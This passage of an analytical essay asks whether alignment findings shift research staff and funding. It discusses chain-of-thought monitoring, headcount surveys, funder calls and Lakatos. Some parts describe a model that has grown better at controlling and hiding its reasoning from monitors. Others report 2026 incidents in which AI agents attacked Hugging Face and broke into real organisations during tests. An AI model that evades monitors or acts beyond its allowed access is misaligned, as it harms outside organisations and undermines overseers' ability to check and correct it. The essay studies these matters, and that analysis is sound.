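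Korbak and colleagues also listed developments that could end the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning, including heavier reinforcement learning, training the reasoning to look good, and new designs that reason without words. They warned that more capable models might do more of their reasoning in activations. They asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model, but did not say how low it could fall before developers should stop relying on monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) went further by linking its assumptions to prediction markets, where falling odds would warn everyone relying on those assumptions.

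In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything in it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling what it wrote.

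OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the change. Testers asked models to follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly.

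OpenAI says the findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers told the model to evade its monitors. Such tests measure whether a model can hide its reasoning, not whether it tends to. But the system card also reports a decline without any such instruction, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing at all. Much of the gap closed when its reasoning was longer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so monitoring should still work on tasks too hard to do without writing, though there are now fewer of them. Tests by the UK institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

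OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better aligned. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better, so this evidence is not fully independent of the bad news about monitoring. The effect may be small here because serious misbehaviour usually shows in a model's actions, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

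Later reports support the same conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that better pre-training improves models' reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over the steps they do write. They call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

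The advice to invest in reading chains of thought was reasonable in 2025, and developers should keep reading them for leads on misbehaviour. They should put less weight on reasoning that looks clean as evidence that a model is safe. A priority that depends on how current models behave needs a date for retesting. For example, a laboratory could rely on chains of thought only while monitors reading them catch at least 90 per cent of planted sabotage, and repeat the test for every new model. OpenAI came close to this when it said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalizes, but it did not specify the limit.

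OpenAI names activation monitoring and confessions as possible alternatives. Both now deserve more effort because the method they would replace has got worse, even though neither alternative has become more reliable.

### Two plans that depend on evidence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the company's work depend on how hard safety turns out to be. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough, and Anthropic might shift towards helping policymakers with AI's wider effects. In an intermediate one, it would concentrate on finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. In a pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent catastrophe and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop dangerous development.

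Anthropic committed to changing direction if other work looked more promising and expected its allocation of resources to "rapidly adjust". The closest it came to naming a trigger was calling the failure of its safety techniques a key indicator of the pessimistic scenario. It did not say how many would have to fail, or how badly. Someone could read the record of unlearning and jailbreaks as that kind of failure, or as ordinary setbacks in the intermediate scenario.

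The essay does identify one hard case, in which a model that passes every difficult test might be either safe or deceiving its testers. Anthropic was betting on interpretability to tell these apart. Findings about interpretability therefore affect more than one agenda in its plan, because they also affect whether Anthropic could recognise which scenario it was in. In July 2026 the essay was still dated 2023.

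Google DeepMind's plan rests on assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four and say what follows from each:

| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it |
|---|---|
| AI can exceed human ability | Uses AI to help supervise AI |
| Powerful systems may arrive by 2030 | Prefers safeguards that fit current training methods |
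| AI research may accelerate itself | Prepares to hand more safety work to AI |
| General capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the resources behind them | Tests its approach step by step and leaves much more capable systems for later |

Stating the assumptions makes it easier to see what would have to change if one failed. Shah and colleagues call the approach exploratory and expect it to evolve. They also describe unlearning as "elusive" so far, and add monitoring and access restrictions to protect against misuse. But in their opening statement of the assumptions, they don't name a measurement that would show any of them to be false. DeepMind's later interpretability programme is more specific, though on a small scale, because it includes a check after about two weeks of exploratory work.

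Astra shows why a measurement would help. A tenfold increase in what a model can do without written reasoning, an ability that matters for oversight, could undermine a safeguard between one round of tests and the next. Such a jump would not refute DeepMind's assumption, which concerns general capabilities. DeepMind could forecast each new model's score on tests of this ability and agree beforehand to move people from step-by-step testing to containment if the score exceeded the forecast by a set margin.

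## Why successes and failures are both read as reasons to continue

Without an agreement of that kind, people can read almost any result as a reason to continue. They can argue that the agenda deserves more support because an experiment worked, which shows promise, or because it failed, which shows that the problem is harder than they thought. Either argument can be right, but it is inconsistent to expect, before the experiment, that both outcomes would strengthen the case for more support.

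### The pattern in published work

Sometimes both conclusions appear in the same paper. Burns and colleagues warned that ordinary training on human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models "without further work", but they also called their results "highly encouraging" because simple changes to the training helped. The two claims are compatible, since a serious problem can still be easy to make progress on. But they didn't name a result that would have made the agenda less attractive, though at least two were possible. If ordinary training had recovered the whole performance gap, there would have been less to do, and if no simple change had helped, the problem would have looked much less tractable.

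DeepMind's team likewise saw either result of its test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as useful. Success would mean that SAEs were "worthy of further refinement", while failure, as Smith and colleagues put it, "gives you an eval" for later SAEs.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood presented their adversarial training techniques as a way to "find and eliminate failures" in a classifier. They fell short of that goal but still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes.

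*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether facts a model has supposedly unlearned can be recovered with indirect questions that require several steps of reasoning. For five unlearning methods, indirect questions recovered more than direct ones in most of the models tested. The paper concludes that current methods are far from robust and offers a new benchmark on which later methods can try to do better.

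DeepMind's team is also the clearest counterexample, because it lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Even so, Smith and colleagues wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They mentioned Matryoshka SAEs, a small training change that had considerably reduced two known flaws. A failed experiment rarely shows which kind of issue caused the failure, so people who want to continue can nearly always assume it is fixable.

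These quotations show that the reasoning is common in print, but they are weak evidence about how people decide what to work on, because papers call for further research by convention.

### The expected-value rule

Before a test, the probability that a method is viable must equal the average of the probabilities that would follow from each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(viable) = Σ P(result) × P(viable | result).

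Each term on the right is the probability that the method is viable and the experiment gives that result, and together the terms cover every case in which the method is viable. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the intuition that just thinking about what an experiment might show adds no information, so it should not change anyone's estimate.

The same holds for an agenda's value. In the earlier example, agenda A is worth 6.4 after a positive result and 1.6 after a negative one, and these average to the 4.0 it was worth before the test. If a positive result raises A's value, a negative one has to lower it.

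Nesov, Ruby and colleagues point out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the changes need not be the same size. Suppose an ambitious agenda worth 4.0 has a 90 per cent chance of failing a test. If failure would lower its value only to 3.5, success would have to raise it to 8.5, because 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 4.0. Researchers on such an agenda can reasonably treat one failure as minor, but they can't dismiss every failure, because the small reductions add up.

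It is hard for outsiders to notice when researchers break the rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches, saw that accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but also took her staying as proof, because they reasoned that the devil must have detained her. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments. Similarly, someone who reads about one experiment sees how the researchers interpreted the result they got, but not how they would have interpreted the opposite one.

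The rule allows continuing after a failure. If agenda B were worth 1 instead of 3, the staff should stay with A after either result, since even A's lower value, 1.6, is more than 1. But the case for A would still be weaker after a failure.

### When a failure opens a new project

The best defence of the pattern is that failures create opportunities. For example, when unlearning failed under retraining, researchers responded with repairs such as the distillation method of Lee and colleagues. Suppose a negative result for agenda A would open a repair project worth 4.5.

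| State of knowledge | Value of A if nobody foresaw the repair project | Value of A if the planner foresaw it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 4.0 | 5.45 |
| After a positive result | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| After a negative result | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A planner who foresaw the repair project should have valued A at 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.45 from the beginning. The failure then lowers A's value from 5.45 to 4.5. The staff should still start the repair project, because 4.5 is more than B's 3, but they have no reason to ask for a larger budget than they had before the test.

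If nobody foresaw the project, the value rises after either result, from 4.0 to 4.5 or 6.4. This is consistent with the rule, which applies only once people have listed every possibility and given each a probability. Real research often produces options that nobody had listed.

However, this defence gets weaker each time people use it. If past failures in a field have usually led to good repair projects, planners should expect the next failure to do the same and include that in their estimate now. They should also give rival agendas the same credit, since B's failures may lead to as many good projects as A's. Some repairs can also be foreseen. Alex Cloud had proposed an early version of removable parts in 2024, so by then a planner who followed the field could have counted it among the options.

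### When a failure alone justifies more effort

A failure can also justify more effort on the same problem without opening a new project, because harder problems can need larger teams. Suppose the chance that a programme succeeds with n units of effort is

1 − exp(−n/k),

where a larger k means a harder problem. The benefit of a little extra effort is the slope of this curve, exp(−n/k) / k. For a programme that spends 10 units, it works out as follows.

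| Difficulty (k) | Chance of success with 10 units | Extra chance of success per additional unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 0.027 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.037 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.009 |

If planners thought k was 5 and a failed pilot convinces them that it is 10, additional effort becomes more valuable, because 10 units no longer come close to being enough. If the pilot convinces them that k is 100, additional effort is worth only a third of what they thought, because another unit hardly helps. At a k of about 25, the value of additional effort is unchanged. A problem that is somewhat harder than expected therefore deserves more effort, but one that is far harder deserves less, so anyone who argues from difficulty has to estimate how difficult the problem is.

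The expected-value rule applies here too. If planners think k is equally likely to be 5 or 10, an additional unit is worth 0.032. A failure that points to 10 raises this to 0.037, but a success that points to 5 lowers it to 0.027. So anyone who uses this reasoning to ask for more people after a failure should be ready to ask for fewer after a success. Burns and colleagues took their partial success as encouragement to do more, which requires a different argument, such as their claim that progress has become easier.

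The calculation is for people still deciding how large a programme should be. It doesn't help a team that has already used its 10 units of effort without the one breakthrough it needed. For that team, the chance that a little more effort brings success is about 1/k per unit, or 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three levels of difficulty, and learning that the problem is harder can only lower that chance.

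### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when scientists may reasonably stick with a theory that has made false predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought they should judge whole research programmes, series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. The core predicts little by itself, so scientists add auxiliary hypotheses, and when a prediction fails they change those and keep the core. For decades Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and Lakatos thought astronomers were right not to abandon the theory.

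Lakatos judges the changes by what they lead to. In a progressive programme, each new theory predicts something its rivals do not, and some of these predictions come true. In a degenerating one, the new theories predict nothing new or their new predictions fail, and the changes only explain away earlier failures.

An alignment agenda is more a method than a theory, but the distinction still applies fairly well. When DeepMind's team fine-tuned its SAEs on chat data, it was testing a change to an auxiliary hypothesis, and the change closed only about half the gap to linear probes. In unlearning, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares models with and without its new component that have forgotten the same amount. After retraining, the models with the component recover less of what they forgot, which is progress on the problem that the relearning tests exposed.

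Lakatos also described how researchers can drift into solving "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". He accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap began by asking how facts can support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. SAE researchers ran a similar risk when they worked on reducing reconstruction error, which exists only because they use SAEs. For a long time, few of them checked whether reducing it helped with anything else.

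The distinction has a serious weakness as a guide to funding, because degenerating programmes can recover. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ was degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. In 1987 Flynn reported large differences in IQ between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

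Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend turned this weakness into a dilemma. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. If the label has no consequences, its purpose is unclear. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that researchers could persist with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. The encyclopedia entry treats the problem as still open. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) adds a neutral third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. Many alignment agendas might fit it, but a funder would still have to decide what to do with them.

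The dilemma is less severe if funders can shrink a programme without ending it. After agenda A's negative result, most of the staff should have moved to B, but a second test of A still had some value. A funder could keep a few people on A to run that test and watch for signs of recovery. The funder would also have to decide how long to wait. Astronomers took almost three centuries to detect the tiny shifts in the positions of stars that Copernicus's theory implied, and funders who expect very powerful AI within ten years can't wait that long.

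### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to name a threshold in advance. In the example, A is worth more than B as long as its chance of being viable is above 0.3, so the staff could agree to leave if the chance falls below that. If the chance starts at 0.4, one failure is enough to bring it below 0.3, provided that failure is at least 1.6 times as likely when the method isn't viable as when it is. Few teams could estimate these numbers well, but even rough estimates would show whether any plausible result could make them leave.

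Google DeepMind comes close to this when it advises researchers to ask whether success on a proxy task would make them believe they had made progress on the real goal. They should also ask whether failure would make them believe it less. If failure wouldn't lower their belief, then by the expected-value rule success can't be good evidence either.

One objection to thresholds is that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. A team could pass its threshold by exploiting quirks of the test. Reserving a second test task that the team has never worked on would reduce this risk but not remove it. Thresholds are also poorly suited to some work. The critic who invoked Newton and Darwin against Google DeepMind's programme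 objected to considering only plans that people expect to work within ten years. That objection has some merit for open-ended exploration, but much less for a method whose supporters already say what it is for.

Strong baselines prevent weak successes from counting as reasons to expand a research programme. SAE probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of 113 datasets when the ordinary probes could read only the last token, but on 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Lakatos similarly gave a programme no credit for predictions that its rivals also made. Of the four remedies, this one has the best record in alignment research, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as discovering unknown concepts, where the appropriate baseline is less clear.

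Time limits, such as DeepMind's two weeks for exploratory work, are easier to apply, but the right limit depends on when success was likely. In the model above, a programme with a k of 5 would miss a deadline of 10 units only 14 per cent of the time, so missing it is strong evidence that something is wrong. A programme with a k of 100 would miss the same deadline 90 per cent of the time even if everything went to plan. A short limit is therefore fair to quick projects but would end nearly all slow ones.

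Judges from outside a research agenda have less reason to want it to continue. Auditing exercises, in which one team hides a goal in a model for another to find, also limit bias because the investigators can't adjust the question to fit their answer. But outside judges know less about which flaws are fixable, and those who work on a rival agenda may want the funding for themselves.

A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by describing an experiment to two groups of outsiders, giving one group the real result and the other the opposite result. It would then ask each group how many people should work on the agenda next year. If both recommended an increase, the laboratory would know that the recommendation did not depend on the result.

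## Whether laboratories and funders have moved people and money

A finding has changed priorities only if someone has moved staff, money or computing time because of it. A few teams have plainly done this. The evidence for the whole field consists of rough headcounts and lists of topics that funders wanted to support, which are too coarse to show anything but a very large shift.

### What would count as a response

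A move counts as a response to a finding if it goes in the direction the finding supports, comes after the finding, and is larger than the growth of the field alone would produce. The people who moved must also give the finding as a reason.

Simple arithmetic helps with the last condition. If an agenda has N₀ people one year and N₁ the next, while the field grows at rate g, the agenda's growth beyond the field's is

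N₁ − (1 + g)N₀.

A September 2025 count of organisations found the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety, growing by about 21 per cent a year. An agenda with 30 people that grew at the same rate would have about 36 a year later. If it had 40 instead, the field's growth would account for all but about four of the ten extra people. Those four might have left another agenda or be new to the field. Both are responses, but only the first makes another agenda smaller.

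The DeepMind interpretability team's move away from basic work on sparse autoencoders meets all four conditions, since growth can't explain why a team would reduce its work in an area. The Center on Long-Term Risk's shift to personas nearly meets them, although some of its own people helped produce the finding. Other teams may have changed direction just as much without publishing their reasons.

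### Headcounts by agenda

The best series of figures comes from three annual surveys. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, appeared in 2023 because nobody had an up-to-date picture of who was working on what, or of "what is abandoned and why". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* followed. The question marks below are the surveyors' own.

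| Agenda | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in 2024 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | No entry | No entry | 30–60 |
| Automated alignment research (at first, OpenAI's Superalignment team) | 30? | 10–50 | No comparable estimate |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
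| Emergent misalignment | Not yet discovered | Not yet discovered | 10–50 |
| Unlearning | No estimate | No estimate | 10–50 |
| Data filtering | No estimate | No estimate | 10–50 |

Reverse-engineering seems to have grown about as fast as the field. At the field's growth rate of 21 per cent a year, 80 people would become 97 in 2024 and 117 in 2025, and both numbers are consistent with the survey.

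Work on sparse autoencoders appears to have grown much faster than the field, although DeepMind's negative results were a reason to reduce it. The midpoints of the ranges rose from 30 people to 75, whereas growth at the field's rate would have brought the number to 36. However, the ranges are compatible with no growth (from 50 to 50) or tenfold growth. The 2025 edition is also poorly timed for measuring a response to DeepMind's results. It covers the year to the end of November, and about a third of that year had passed before DeepMind published them in March. People who read them then would have needed some months to finish what they were doing.

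Weak-to-strong generalization shows the clearest apparent decline, from a midpoint of 30 people to a midpoint of 11. In 2023 the surveyors thought the large laboratories were "betting the farm on scalable oversight", so a real decline would be a striking reversal. But some of the missing people may be listed under another heading. The 2025 edition has separate entries for debate, which has no headcount, and for synthetic data for alignment, which has 50 to 150 people. The synthetic data entry describes the approach as especially useful for superhuman models and refers readers to weak-to-strong generalization. No published result had given researchers a strong reason to leave the area, since Burns and colleagues had called their findings encouraging.

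Emergent misalignment is the best example of a finding that moved people across the field. The agenda grew from nothing to between 10 and 50 FTEs in about nine months, and overall growth can't explain an increase from zero. Most of these people presumably chose the subject because of the result. It is less clear what other work they left, if any. The field grew by 21 per cent, or a little over 100 people, in the year to September 2025, so newcomers could account for the whole agenda. Some people may already have been doing similar work under another name, since the 2024 edition had an entry for finding odd features of current models.

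The survey has no estimate for unlearning from before the relearning tests, and its 2025 range is the same for unlearning and data filtering. The figures therefore fit either a large shift from one to the other or no shift at all.

None of these agendas had closed by the end of 2025. The survey has a "graveyard" for lines of work known to be inactive, and its two entries that year were half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR and a proposed science of evaluations. The findings could still have made some agendas smaller, and most of them justified no more than that.

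### Papers by topic

Counting papers avoids guesses about staff, though it measures output rather than effort. Sparse autoencoders made up 5.5 per cent of the links in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, almost unchanged from 5.7 per cent in the 2024 edition. The number of outputs on them rose from 17 to 44, but the whole collection grew from about 300 links to about 800, partly because the surveyors searched harder.

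Work on scalable oversight grew more slowly than the collection as a whole. The 2024 edition lists about 11 works on weak-to-strong generalization, debate and related ways of supervising models with other models. The closest entries in the 2025 edition contain at most 18, and would have needed about 29 to keep pace. The headcounts show a change in the same direction, but these figures don't identify the cause. They would look the same if a laboratory had stopped publishing its oversight work.

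Emergent misalignment had 17 papers in its first year, compared with 18 for unlearning and 4 for data filtering. The data filtering count understates the work on pre-training, the approach that the relearning results favoured, because some of the unlearning papers also concern it.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The surveyors call their work shallow. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and they used only public information. Their estimates of how many people work on iterative alignment, the ordinary training that companies use to make models behave, show how uncertain the numbers are. They estimated about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. The drop probably reflects a different guess, since companies were not halving this work while the field grew by a fifth.

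The headcounts can also miss changes that the surveyors themselves noticed. In 2023 and 2024 they reported what they considered an obvious turn towards control, which means getting useful work out of models that may be trying to undermine their developers. Yet their estimate of how many people worked on it went from "10?" to 9, because both numbers covered mainly one organisation, Redwood Research. The headcounts are therefore weak evidence that other shifts didn't happen.

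Staffing estimates may also contain copying errors. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives a range of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents and lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its people. The survey's catch-all entry for other interpretability work has the same range and begins with the same names, so one entry's estimate may have been copied into the other. A reader from the research company AE Studio found that the entry on its work listed three papers with invented titles and linked to a critique that did not exist, and suspected that a language model had produced them. The surveyors had used language models to sort papers and extract details, and say they checked the results closely.

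One person can also count under several agendas. The 2025 ranges for interpretability add up to 384 people at the low end and 934 at the high end. In the count of organisations, those classified under interpretability employ 122 people. Part of the gap comes from interpretability researchers at places like DeepMind, which that count classified as miscellaneous. Still, the two estimates are for the same year and differ threefold, which is more than any change in staffing one would hope to find.

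The count of organisations also has weaknesses. It gives OpenAI 15 people in technical safety, while an incomplete list compiled by Arb Research already names 17. It lists Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A safety researcher at a university objected that it misses the many academics whose departments don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and its compiler agreed. Laboratory staff and academics are probably the most likely to work on several of these agendas, so their absence could hide the movements in question.

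The clearest shift in the count is towards policy, governance and advocacy. From 2022 to 2025, the number of people in these areas rose from about 100 to about 500, while technical staff roughly doubled from 300 to 600, so the non-technical share of the field rose from 25 to 45 per cent. The count relies on guesses about individual organisations, but these could be badly wrong without reversing the shift. The 2024 survey also recorded the change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had become a policy group. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, had made governance research its top recommendation after four years of recommending technical safety. Governments had also created new institutes that needed staff, and none of the seven findings explains any of these moves.

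### What funders asked for

Money is harder to trace than people. The 2025 survey stopped collecting funding figures, and earlier editions often give the budget of a whole organisation. The 2023 edition, for example, lists the same $5.3 million for Redwood Research under two agendas. Calls for proposals are more useful because funders have to choose topics and publish them on a known date.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, requested proposals in 21 research directions and expected to spend about $40 million. Two of the directions were "robust unlearning" and "alternatives to adversarial training". Both look like responses to earlier failures, since the relearning tests and the sleeper agents experiment had already come out. The funder asked for a repair in the first case and a replacement in the second, so each failure created a new project instead of simply reducing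 support for an old one. That is defensible if the money for the new project comes out of the old approach, but the list of topics doesn't show whether it did.

The same call came out weeks before the findings on sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment, so it can't have been a response to either. It already included monitoring a model's activations, the use that DeepMind's results would soon favour, and finding the features that models represent. Someone who looked only at grants awarded later in 2025 might think DeepMind's paper had caused a preference the funder already had.

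By the end of that year, the survey listed Coefficient Giving as a supporter of research on sparse autoencoders, unlearning, and emergent misalignment, the last of which received more than $1 million. A funder this large can add a new agenda without withdrawing from an older one, so detecting a change in its priorities would require knowing how much it gave to each topic before and after a finding, preferably as a share of all its technical grants.

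The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. It invited proposals from many fields, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. The call came after the results on sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment, but it was so broad that it is hard to attribute any part of it to them. Its theoretical side looks more like a continuation of the institute's existing work than a response to experiments. The 2025 survey lists an agenda on mathematical guarantees for safety methods that the institute funds, with 5 to 10 people. Its researchers include Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate.

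Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, joined the Alignment Project as a partner. It also supports Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for explaining AI models. The 2024 survey lists four backers for Transluce: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. In 2025 the same four appear under a new entry on training language models to explain their own internal processes. The simplest explanation is that they had already funded Transluce when its researchers took up the new subject. Funding can therefore reach work on a new finding within months even if no funder has changed its priorities, and a funder's list of supported topics partly reflects its grantees' choices.

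### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how many people and how much computing time can move for reasons that have little to do with findings. The company announced the team in 2023 to prepare for aligning an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person. The team had 30 people, according to a guess in the 2023 survey. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, worth about $100 million by the survey's estimate. No other agenda in the survey had resources on this scale, apart from ordinary training to make models behave.

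OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than six months after publishing the team's paper "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed for some time with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

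Closing the team fails two of the four conditions. It went against the team's main experimental result, which had encouraged further work, and the reasons Leike gave concerned the company's priorities rather than evidence about the method. Someone who saw only the headcounts could easily mistake the later decline in weak-to-strong research for a judgment on the method.

When the Superalignment team ended, part of its agenda moved to Anthropic with Leike, and one of the 2024 surveyors thought OpenAI's alignment science group was doing relevant work too. By the end of 2025, Arb Research found "No named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI but noted that a new misalignment research team was coming.

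Company leaders may have limited power over what individual researchers do. The survey quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of his researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right, companies steer research mainly through hiring, computing time and decisions about whether to keep a team together. The Superalignment team's history suggests that these decisions can matter more than a good result, because its thirty people had a promising method but could not continue the agenda in its original form after losing the company's support.

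### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, incidents prompted staff moves faster than any of the seven findings had. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It also stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

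OpenAI changed how it used computing time. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

The 150 engineers Anthropic moved are equal to a quarter of the 600 technical safety staff counted in 2025. They outnumber the people the field added in a typical recent year, and are 3 to 15 times the number estimated to be working on emergent misalignment. Anthropic moved them within about seven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while the Center on Long-Term Risk took about five months to move to personas, which was among the quickest documented responses to a paper.

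The comparison overstates the relative effect of incidents, though. Anthropic's engineers came from product teams, so they added to the company's protective work without taking staff from any alignment agenda. They were also assigned to keep intruders out and customer data private, which is different work from studying how a model generalizes or whether it has hidden goals. Among researchers who switched between alignment agendas, the documented effect of the 2026 incidents is much smaller, and may be smaller than the effect of emergent misalignment. A large company's announcement is also easier to notice than dozens of researchers separately choosing new projects after reading a paper.

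The pauses were temporary, and computing time withheld from training doesn't automatically go to safety research. Still, the pauses delayed OpenAI's most important models. No published experiment on unlearning, debate or sparse autoencoders is known to have caused a similar delay.

Incidents probably move more people and computing time inside laboratories than papers do, especially in the short term. Papers seem to have more influence on which research methods people choose, and they affect which tools are available when an incident happens. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI had an urgent reason to monitor its agents more closely, and earlier research on activation probes had already given it a way to do so with little computation.

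Incidents are an unreliable guide to research priorities because some failures are much easier to see than others. An agent that escapes from a test leaves logs and victims, and someone has to respond by a certain date. If an unlearning method only hides knowledge, there is no incident until someone retrains the model and misuses it. Laboratories that wait for incidents will tend to spend more on the visible failures. Whether Anthropic's move was a lasting change of priorities or an emergency repair will be clearer from how many of the 150 engineers are still doing the new work a year later.

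## What slows a change of direction, and when slowness is justified

A company can reassign 150 engineers within weeks of an attack, but a researcher who learns that a rival method works better may have to give up skills, half-finished projects and some standing among colleagues to switch to it. Economists have measured several of these losses in other sciences, mostly in biomedicine. Some of the delay these losses cause is reasonable.

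### Skills

Specialists know which experiments tend to fail and which results would be new, and much of this knowledge loses its value when they change subject. Hill and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, call the result the "pivot penalty": the further a scientist's new work is from their earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, praises the data but recommends more attention to the benefits of pivoting and to other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis. Another possible problem is that scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to change subject, and their next papers might have done badly even if they had stayed.

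The penalty probably exists in alignment too, but many changes of direction there are small. Someone who switches from sparse autoencoders to linear probes still works with the same models, activations and code. Switching from interpretability to the theory of debate would require learning much more.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites applications on topics it has chosen. Myers compared those topics with the earlier work of scientists who could have applied, and also looked at the sums on offer. Similarity between the topic and a scientist's earlier work affected whether they applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly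 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The best-known estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's direction comes from the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A change of one standard deviation, which the draft calls a small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. The published abstract refers only to "a substantial amount of funding". It adds that the extra cost may be worth paying, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

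The $1 million figure shouldn't be applied to alignment, where many projects last months and need little equipment beyond computing time. The importance of similarity between a researcher's current work and the new topic is more likely to apply. If it does, a funder who asks for "robust unlearning" will mostly hear from people who already work on unlearning, and will have trouble attracting researchers whose work is less related.

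### Timetables and organisations

A typical NIH project runs for five years, and about 80 per cent of projects carry over from one year's budget to the next. The agency could therefore redirect only about a fifth of its projects in the first year after a finding without breaking commitments. Doctoral students also find it hard to change direction, because a thesis usually needs several connected pieces of work.

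Alignment has more short posts, which should help the field respond to findings faster. New fellows have no earlier project to finish, which may help explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk took up research on personas so quickly.

An organisation founded around one method has more to lose by changing direction than a single researcher does, since its hiring, software and case to funders may all depend on that method. There is little evidence on this in alignment. Redwood Research largely dropped adversarial training, and Transluce added a new subject with the same four backers. But both organisations survived, so we can't learn from them how often a group closes when its method fails, or keeps going too long.

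### Reputations

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and 3,076 small subfields in which those scientists had recently published. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died.

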